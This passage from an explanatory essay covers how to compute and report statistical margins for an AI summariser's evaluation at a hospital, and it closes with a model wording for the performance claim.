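Laboratories often get a smaller margin by combining independent errors as the square root of the sum of their squares. With 8.8 points for chance and 3 for changed inputs, that gives √(8.8² + 3²), or 9.3 points, instead of the 11.8 from adding them. This makes sense if both errors are random and can partly cancel. A shift towards unfamiliar notes is not random in this sense, and the developer has only a limit on its size, so adding the errors is safer.

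Stacking can also hide which steps made the margin large. If an assessor applied Hoeffding's bound to the 47 successes, the result would be 76.7%, and the system would fail before anyone subtracted an allowance. The hospital might conclude that the summariser was poor, even though 8.5 points of the margin came from an unsuitable formula. The developer and the hospital might also each subtract 3 points for the same change in the notes.

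Reporting each part separately makes such mistakes easy to find and shows where better evidence would help most. If stricter software justified cutting the total allowances from 6 points to 4, the number of tests needed would fall from about 425 to about 205. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) similarly argues for expressing confidence in a safety claim as a probability, because this can show developers which doubts matter most and when they have done enough work.

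Separate reporting does not make a 50-note test more likely to accept a good system. A developer who can't get more tests or better evidence has to accept the risk that a good system will fail, or agree on a lower requirement with the hospital beforehand. Dropping an allowance without disclosing it would put patients at greater risk of getting a system that falls short of the requirement.

### A model statement of the claim

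Official guidance offers little help with the final wording. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, leaves the interpretation of results outside the scope of its best-practice document on evaluations. NIST warns that benchmark reports may rest on unstated assumptions or mix up different notions of performance. A good statement therefore names the population and the assumptions, and keeps the claim apart from the evidence and the argument that connects them, as Lee and colleagues do in their templates. For the summariser, it could read:

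> Version 2.3 of the summariser produces an acceptable summary for at least 82% of the notes that pass the intake software at this hospital, which meets the requirement of 80%. In March, 47 of 50 summaries (94%) were acceptable. The hospital picked 50 doctors at random and one recent note from each. Two clinicians marked every summary under the scoring rule in the test plan, which counts a missing summary as a failure. The exact 95% lower bound is 85.2%, from which we subtract 3 points for changed inputs and round down. We make no allowance for related items or grading errors, for the reasons in the attached budget. We assume that at most 3% of notes will be of kinds that the test did not include, and that the mix of other notes will stay the same. We base these assumptions on the design of the intake software, and the 95% confidence does not cover the possibility that they are wrong. The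 summariser would still meet the requirement if changes lowered the success rate by up to 5.2 points. We chose this version before the test, tested no other version on these notes and make no other claim from them. The claim concerns the average over all notes. It does not limit how harmful an unacceptable summary may be, or guarantee the same rate for each doctor. It ends on 30 September, or earlier if anyone changes the model, its instructions or the intake software, or if a monthly check finds that more than 3% of notes are of untested kinds.
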